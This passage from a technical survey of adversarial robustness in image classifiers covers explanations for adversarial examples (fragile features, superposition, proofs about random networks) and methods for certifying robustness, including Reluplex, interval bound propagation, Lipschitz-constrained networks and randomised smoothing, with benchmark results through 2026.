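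Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just copying the old one, whose answers had determined the labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also worked when the two networks had different architectures, so the images could not merely be encoding the old network's weights. Their own hypothesis was that the new network learned the old one's features, and they argued that these could help on real test images only if they were already useful.

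*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that other adversarial examples carry no useful features. Nakkiran trained eleven CIFAR-10 networks of the same design from different random starting weights and attacked one of them. At each PGD step, he moved the image in a direction that made the attacked network prefer the target class and the other ten prefer the correct class. The resulting perturbation exploits only what is peculiar to the attacked network. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table shows his results for ℓ∞ perturbations.

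| Measure | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfers to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the examples, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the same network, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, as a person would. Even with ordinary PGD, his network did better on the shifted labels than on the correct ones. When he ran ordinary PGD under an ℓ2 limit instead, the network scored higher on the correct labels (33.2%) than on the shifted ones (27.3%). The advantage of invisible features over visible ones therefore depends on the details of the attack.

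Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile features on any sensible definition. Every image is either almost black or almost white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the classes and withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

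Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this. They had meant to claim only that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all of them do. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthened the link between useful features and transfer, because the perturbations that carried no features also failed to transfer.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often real attacks use each kind. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights, and measured how much an adversarial perturbation changed the copies' average answer. A large change suggests that the perturbation altered features that all the networks use. If the average hardly changes, the perturbation is a bug in one network. When perturbations were small, a sizeable share of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs, but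 when they were larger, most attacks used shared features.

The small rotations, crops and colour changes used in training also undid most of the bugs. When Crawford and colleagues applied them to examples made by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% returned to the correct class, whereas 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's class.

Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well. The attacker could manipulate their shared features only with changes of about 32/255, far above the usual limit. However, four copies of the same architecture could share a defect unrelated to the data, and this measure would count that defect as a feature.

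It is also unclear how general the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-examined them across different ways of training a network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for cases where these features mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs. It describes work from 2023 as showing that the features are useful only when a network learns from labels. If so, they are real patterns, but more specialised than the shape of a cat's ears.

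### Superposition

The experiment with mislabelled images shows what attackers exploit in the data, but not how a network represents it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute vulnerability to the way networks store features. Interpretability researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with n outputs can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly and few are active at once, an arrangement called superposition.

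Overlapping features interfere with each other, because activating one slightly activates the others. Suppose a "cat" feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. On a normal image, perhaps two of these are active, and the cat feature changes little. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 raises the cat feature by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.0, which could be as much as a real cat would produce. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

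Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a small model that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The model squeezes 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When the input features are rarely active, the model learns to store more of them than it has hidden units. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such models, with features active from 10% to 100% of the time. The more features a model stored per hidden unit, the more an attack increased its reconstruction error, except that vulnerability dipped when the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

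They then tested the reverse effect by training the models on adversarial examples. The resulting robust models stored fewer features per unit than the ordinary ones, which had about twice as much interference on average. Some of the robust models resisted attack better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects in a small classification network. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks worked when it had fewer dimensions than classes, and increasing the number of classes without adding dimensions lowered robust accuracy.

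Their model also reproduced transfer. When the input features were unrelated to one another, each training run arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. When the features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, every run arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from real image classifiers is much weaker. Nobody can yet directly control the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis instead varied robustness and looked for a change in superposition. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on their layers. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activity using a few features from a long list. With the number of active features fixed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust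 networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpreted as a sign of less superposition.

They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 on average and PGD examples activated 351. FGSM examples activated only 128, but FGSM also often fools undefended networks, so a successful attack doesn't seem to require a large rise in active features.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention by adding a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, they measured how each attack changed the scores of the classes it wasn't targeting, then compared those changes with the ones expected from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and fell to 0.16 when it had ten, so that the classes no longer had to overlap. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions.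 They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. Strong weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, squeezed the representation into fewer dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79.

Superposition could also be partly a by-product of using non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the 20-unit model with 30 strong input features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. The design nearly guaranteed this outcome, because the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones and an attack of the size used could easily swamp the weak ones. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. The experiment shows how Gorton and Lewis's measurements on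 ResNet18 could arise even if superposition had not caused the vulnerability.

### Proofs about random networks and gradient descent

Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even before training. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) studied ReLU networks with random weights whose layers get narrower from input to output. They proved that for most such networks and most inputs x, an adversarial example exists within a Euclidean distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values, and that gradient descent finds it. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so this distance is about 2% of the image's Euclidean norm, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

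*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the requirement that layers get narrower with one that allowed almost any combination of widths, and showed that a single gradient step was enough to find the adversarial example. The proof works by showing that these networks are very close to linear near a given input, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, at least for untrained networks.

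*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Because the first layer's random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the proof can treat every rotation of an input as equally likely. For activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), at least half of all rotations lead to each answer, counting a score of zero as both. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half the space, so an input that gets the opposite answer is almost always nearby.

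For an input with d channels at each position, the distance in Daniely's theorem shrinks as 1/√d or faster. A colour photograph has only three channels, and when d is that small, the theorem allows changes larger than the image. It is therefore of little use for a standard first layer applied to pixels. It is more useful for fully connected networks, where d is the size of the whole image, and for layers with many channels.

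These theorems all concern random networks, which are the starting point of training and classify images no better than chance. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer after training by an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Among the networks that fit the training data, this procedure favours those that separate the classes with small weights. In the settings they studied, every network it can converge to has adversarial examples, even though a robust network that fits the same data exists.

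The harmful direction is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Moving an image in this direction raises the input to every hidden unit that favours class +1 and lowers the input to every unit that favours class −1. The same perturbation therefore fools the network on all the images if it is subtracted from those in class +1 and added to those in class −1.

The proof applies only when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can't meet this condition because they have only 3,072 dimensions, so the theorem doesn't directly cover any network in the earlier experiments. It does show that gradient descent can fail to find a robust solution even when one exists, a possibility that Goodfellow and colleagues had left open in 2014.

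### What each cause would mean for a defence

Most of these explanations are compatible. Linearity describes how small changes add up, fragile features help to explain which changes matter, and superposition is one way a network could come to mix features. Only the original pocket hypothesis, in which tiny pockets are scattered everywhere, conflicts with the evidence, because adversarial examples fill broad regions and transfer between networks. Nakkiran's examples fit a weaker version of the hypothesis that the evidence doesn't rule out.

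These explanations lead to different expectations about defences. Bugs specific to one network should be easy to remove. Early stopping was enough to remove them on the black and white squares, and Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, protects specifically against bugs. If bugs were the main cause, ordinary progress in training would have made networks fairly robust by now, but a normally trained CIFAR-10 network still has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

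If networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, a defence needs networks that are more strongly non-linear near each image, which are hard to train. Adding non-linear steps without training for robustness doesn't help. Defences that did this shattered their gradients, but attacks still broke them.

Fragile features imply that a robust network will be less accurate on clean images, because it has to ignore information that helps classify them. It should also need more training images, since it learns less from each one. Clean accuracy did fall at first with adversarial training, and extra images brought most of the later gains. But the loss of accuracy seems to shrink with enough data. The 2024 record network is only about a point less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one, so the robust features in CIFAR-10 must be nearly sufficient on their own. Ilyas and colleagues themselves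 describe a simple dataset with fragile features on which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier.

A network with less superposition gives its features more room but can store fewer of them, so robust networks should have to be larger. Mądry and colleagues did find that small networks failed at adversarial training. But in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula, network size accounts for only a small part of the remaining loss, so a lack of capacity probably isn't the main limit on the best networks now.

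None of these causes would make a complete defence impossible. Even Vardi and colleagues' result concerns data for which a robust network exists. But the theorems about random networks and gradient descent suggest that networks won't be robust unless they are trained specifically to be.

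## Proofs that a given network is robust at a given image

Testing a network with attacks gives an upper estimate of its accuracy under attack, while certificates give a lower bound. A certificate proves that a given network's prediction for a given image stays the same under every perturbation in a stated set, so no future attack within that set can change it.

A network can be fragile even when proofs about its robustness are easy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear classifier as an example. A simple formula gives the exact distance from any image to the classifier's decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A network can also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Research on certificates therefore aims both to find better proofs and to train networks for which good proofs exist.

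### Checking a ReLU network case by case

A very small network is enough to show how exact verification works. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The network has two ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

Here m is the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other class's. On the clean image, m = 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. The network is robust at this image if m stays positive for every x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and every x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

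The input to the first unit lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so that unit is always active and behaves like a linear function. The input to the second lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the unit may be active or inactive, and the verifier has to consider both cases:

- If it is active, m = 0.7 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If it is inactive, m = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1. This case requires x₁ + x₂ to be at most 0.6, and under that condition m is at least 0.3.

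The smallest possible margin is 0.1, so no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Within each case the network is linear, so linear programming can find the exact minimum margin even for images with thousands of pixels.

The difficulty is that each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided units give 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases with an algorithm that extends the simplex method for linear programming. The algorithm lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds were often tight enough that none of the others needed splitting.

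Reluplex was tested on 45 networks that chose turns in a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved robustness at several inputs, but it took much longer when larger perturbations were allowed. For one input, it needed 6 seconds at a limit of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Networks that classify CIFAR-10 images well have 3,072 inputs and far more than 300 units.

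### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to encode 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, in a ReLU network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether each variable in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c" can be set to true or false so that every clause holds.

To build the network, give it one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For "not c", use 1 − c. Each clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ then becomes

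y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs zero and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. The network adds up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. Two more ReLUs per variable rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input produces that total therefore solves the puzzle.

A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding a counterexample, or proving that none exists, is as hard as any problem in NP, and nobody knows a method that solves every NP problem quickly.

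The theorem concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no quick verifier works for every ReLU network. A robust network could still have a quick proof, because a trained image classifier need not resemble an encoded puzzle, and a developer can train a network to be easy to verify.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results of an annual competition for verification tools. In the main track, each tool had to prove or refute 3,373 properties within fixed time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 and refuted 1,182 with counterexamples, settling 3,164 in total. It computes fast approximate bounds on a graphics processor and splits units into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two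 months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

Reluplex took days on the collision-avoidance networks, but three tools have now settled all 186 properties, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The table gives the winner's results on this benchmark and some harder ones.

| Networks | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
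| VGG16, on ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, on CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, on TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The overall success rate of 94% is weak evidence about image classifiers, because almost a third of the properties concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. The VGG16 row looks impressive because the network has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties let the attacker change only one pixel. The benchmark designers also left out many easy cases, and they chose the 60 properties in the last row to include many that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve.

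The full test sets behind that last row give a better indication. Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks for certification on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. Timeouts were most frequent, at 14% of images, for a wide CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 2/255.

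Networks trained only against attacks are hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network that kept 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. They could not certify it with α,β-CROWN at any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust at some of those images, but nobody can currently prove it. The record networks on RobustBench are far larger, so verifying them exactly is presumably even harder.

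### Training a network on its own bounds

A positive lower bound on the minimum margin is enough to prove robustness, so a verifier does not have to compute the exact minimum. If the bound is fast enough to compute at every training step, the developer can train the network to increase it.

Soon after Reluplex, two groups proved bounds on error rates by relaxing the problem. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced each undecided ReLU with a triangle containing every pair of input and output values the unit could have. This turns the whole network into one linear program, which can overestimate the network's vulnerability but never underestimate it. They computed a valid bound without solving the program exactly, using a single pass through a network much like the backpropagation pass. They proved that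 their MNIST network had an error rate of at most 5.8% at ε = 0.1. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, for networks with one hidden layer. They proved an error rate of at most 35% for the same perturbations.

Both were real guarantees, whereas most other defences published by then soon failed. But MNIST is an easy dataset to defend, and ε = 0.1 is a small limit for it.

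### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which now underlies most certified training, is cruder than either of these. It tracks only the lowest and highest values each unit could take. To get the lowest output of a linear layer, it uses the lowest input wherever the weight is positive and the highest input wherever the weight is negative. It does the reverse for the highest output. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

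In the two-pixel network above, x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The intervals for the two units are:

h₁: from 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

h₂: from 0 (since 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.6 is negative) to 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3

The lowest margin is then 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1, or −0.1. IBP fails to certify this image, although the case-by-case check found a true minimum of +0.1. The error arises because h₁ is lowest when x₁ = 0.4, while h₂ is highest when x₁ = 0.6, and no single image has both values. IBP does not account for the pixel the two units share, and in a deep network such errors build up from layer to layer.

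Even so, training on this bound works better than training on tighter ones. Melis and colleagues cite two earlier explanations. The first is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth, and so harder for gradient descent to optimize. The second is that IBP, though generally crude, produces fairly accurate intervals on networks trained with it.

The cost is accuracy. Training on IBP alone penalises a network for perturbations that cannot actually occur, and it becomes too cautious. Recent methods therefore mix two losses. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss on PGD examples, which is usually too low, and the IBP loss, which is too high. AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues introduced, combines them as

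(1 − α) · KL( teacher on clean image ‖ student on attacked image ) + α · (IBP loss)

The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design, and KL is the same divergence as in TRADES. In experiments on TinyImageNet, α ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05, so a small weight on the IBP loss was enough. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training doesn't prove that the network is robust. α,β-CROWN computes the certificates after training.

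### Certified accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the leading alternatives. The table combines some of their results with results for the networks Kaulen trained for the competition.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Competition network | 83.54% | 66.04% |
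| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP alone | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide competition network | 41.89% | 28.35% |

In the usual CIFAR-10 setting of 8/255, SortNet has the best certified accuracy, 40.39%. It does not use ReLUs and gets its certificates from its architecture, as the next part explains. Among ReLU networks, AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy, 35.84%, barely half a point more than IBP alone. Recent refinements have helped a lot at 2/255, where IBP alone gives only 55.99%, but hardly at all at 8/255.

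Better verifiers would not change this much. AutoAttack leaves the AD-CERT network with 36.69% accuracy at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. This range is unusually narrow, so almost all of the network's robustness is already provable. But the network is not very robust, and neither are the other certified networks. The strongest adversarially trained network classifies about 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, far more than any of these certified networks gets right with no attack.

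Part of that gap is due to size, since the certified networks in this comparison are smaller than the record network. But making a network provably robust lowers its accuracy even when its size stays the same. Melis and colleagues' student network had the same architecture as its teacher, yet its clean accuracy was 20 points lower and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 5 points lower.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

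Another approach is to build the proof into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For the vector of logits F and the ℓ2 norm, this means

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

A certified radius follows in a few lines. Suppose a perturbation lowers the highest logit by a and raises the second-highest by b. Those two changes are part of the total change in F, so √(a² + b²) is at most L · ‖δ‖₂. For a given value of √(a² + b²), the sum a + b is largest when a = b, and it then equals √2 times that value. So the gap between the two logits shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The same argument holds for any other class, which starts further behind. The answer cannot change as long as

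‖δ‖₂ < (highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and logits of 2.0 and 1.8, the radius is 0.2/1.414, or 0.141, which is just over 36/255. The proof takes one ordinary run of the network. When the ℓ∞ norm is used for both the perturbation and the change in logits, each logit can move by at most L · ‖δ‖∞, so the divisor is 2L instead of √2 · L. SortNet has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm, which is why it does well at 8/255.

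Most ordinary networks also have a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows a useful value for it. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an easy upper bound. ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is the most by which it can stretch any vector. Ten linear layers that can each double a vector's length give a bound of 1,024, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.141 to 0.00014. Dividing the logits by 1,024 would bring L down to 1, but it would shrink the margin by the same factor, so the radius wouldn't change.

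The usual solution is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 and train the network to produce large margins under that constraint. Ideally, layers shouldn't shrink vectors either. If they do, the bound of 1 greatly overestimates how much the output can change, and the certified radius is smaller than it needs to be. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

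### LipNeXt

Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which for years limited these networks to modest sizes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters. It updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a nearly orthogonal matrix computed from the first few terms of a series. Small errors accumulate, so once per pass through the training data it replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

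They also had to replace convolutions, the layers that normally combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. So their network shifts some channels by one position in each direction and lets the orthogonal matrices mix the results. Its non-linear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs.

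The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for three ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, no extra images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million parameters, generated images added | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

A clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to that of an ordinary network. The improvement over the first row came from training on extra images generated by a diffusion model. Without them, enlarging the network raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, as overfitting does in adversarial training.

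On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for two radii. One certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. The other certified 22.4% at radius 1, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The best earlier network of this kind certified 14.2% at radius 1. The gain at 36/255 was smaller, because an earlier network with 86 million parameters had certified 40.7% with the help of generated images, which LipNeXt did not use here.

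Size still seems to help. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Depth was less useful, and going from 64 to 128 layers added nothing. (A theorem in a later section links smoothness to size in a more general way.)

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates for networks of any design and size by changing the classifier instead of analysing it. They turned any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, which outputs the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the image.

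If the top class wins with probability p above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. To see where this comes from, imagine the least favourable base classifier. It answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. If noisy copies of the image land on the cat side with probability p, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary by that distance leaves exactly half the copies on each side, and the vote is tied. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other arrangement of the answers loses votes faster.

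With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. The proof depends on nothing about the base classifier except p, so the method is very general and an attacker with white-box access cannot get around the guarantee.

### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. If that value isn't above one half, the classifier abstains. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance for each image that the radius is too large.

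The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose every copy gets the same answer. With 1,000 copies, one can conclude at 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on p rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.9, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by only about half. More noise also increases the radius, but makes the images harder to recognise and so lowers p.

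Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a developer can reduce the error rate sharply by sampling moderately more, and the implementation errors described below are not negligible by comparison. Their objection to the amount of computation is harder to answer. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most studies have tested at most 1,000 images. In October 2026 Brau and colleagues still listed the computation and the probabilistic guarantee as the two main obstacles to using the method.

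### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. They certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did much better without training anything. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing Gaussian noise in many steps, so it already contains an excellent denoiser. They added the noise, rescaled the image to match the step at which the model expects that much noise, removed all the noise in a single step, and passed the result to a standard classifier. The certificate treats the base classifier as a black box, so it still holds when that classifier consists of two networks. The method certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.

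Attackers had broken earlier denoising defences, but this proof depends on the vote. It would hold even if the denoiser were useless, though the certified radii would then be small.

LipNeXt's 22.4% at radius 1 is well below both smoothing results at that radius, including the one from 2019. So deterministic methods still trail smoothing on large photographs, although they certify an image in one run and their guarantee has no sampling error.

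### Why smoothing weakens under the ℓ∞ norm

Smoothing gives an ℓ2 radius. If each of an image's d values changes by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is ε · √d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For the example with R = 1.16, this is about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072. On ImageNet photographs of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the guaranteed radius is about 0.8/255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

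More noise cannot make up for this. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet through the ℓ2 norm would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even if the top class received 99.99% of the votes, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be 3.3, more than three times the range from black to white.

Several theorems from 2020 show that other kinds of noise would not do much better for the ℓ∞ norm. Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation of order ε · √d in almost every pixel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that for a wide class of noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the largest ℓ∞ radius smoothing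 can certify falls in proportion to 1/√d.

The theorems apply to proofs that use only the vote. Yang, Duan and colleagues point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that a method that used more information about the base classifier could in principle do better. The smoothed classifier may also resist much larger ℓ∞ changes than can be proved from the vote. But smoothing in its present form seems unable to certify robustness at 8/255 on full-size photographs.

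### Comparing figures for different norms

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7% for LipNeXt and 40.39% for SortNet, but this doesn't show that LipNeXt is twice as robust, because the two figures cover changes of different sizes. LipNeXt's figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the image, each value moves by 0.65/255, which is less than one step (1/255). SortNet's figure is for changes of up to eight steps in every value, which can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, or 443/255.

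The table converts the main ℓ2 radii in this section into the ℓ∞ limits they guarantee.

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ guarantee on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ guarantee on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 108/255 | 1.9/255 | 0.28/255 |
| 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 1.16 | 5.3/255 | 0.8/255 |

The conversion understates the ℓ2 guarantees in one respect, because they also cover larger changes to a few values. The only problem is that the ℓ2 radii commonly used on CIFAR-10 are small, so high percentages at those radii are much easier to achieve than the same percentages at 8/255.

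### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but researchers compute it on test images whose labels they know. Someone who uses the network on a new photograph gets the radius without the label. They can use certified accuracy to estimate how often answers on similar images will be both correct and stable, but they can't use it to determine whether this answer is correct.

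The certificate also covers only one image. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of robustness, in which no two nearby inputs may produce very different outputs. Verifying it requires two copies of the network and a search over all inputs, and they managed it only for small networks. A Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, but the radius it gives shrinks to zero as the input approaches a decision boundary, and every classifier that predicts more than one class has such boundaries.

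A certificate also does not cover changes outside its perturbation set, such as rotations or glare. Verifiers can handle some of these if someone describes them mathematically. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers the views from a camera that moves or turns slightly, and the winner settled 99 of its 100 properties. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and each new kind of change needs its own description and proof.

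Finally, a proof about a network's equations may not hold for the program that runs it, because verifiers usually model exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in ordinary double-precision arithmetic and checked regularly for accumulated rounding errors, but warned that they still could not strictly guarantee its results. Rounding also caused problems with counterexamples in the competition. An altered input very close to the decision boundary can change the network's answer on one computer but not on another, so for 2026 the organisers specified the exact software they used to check every submission.

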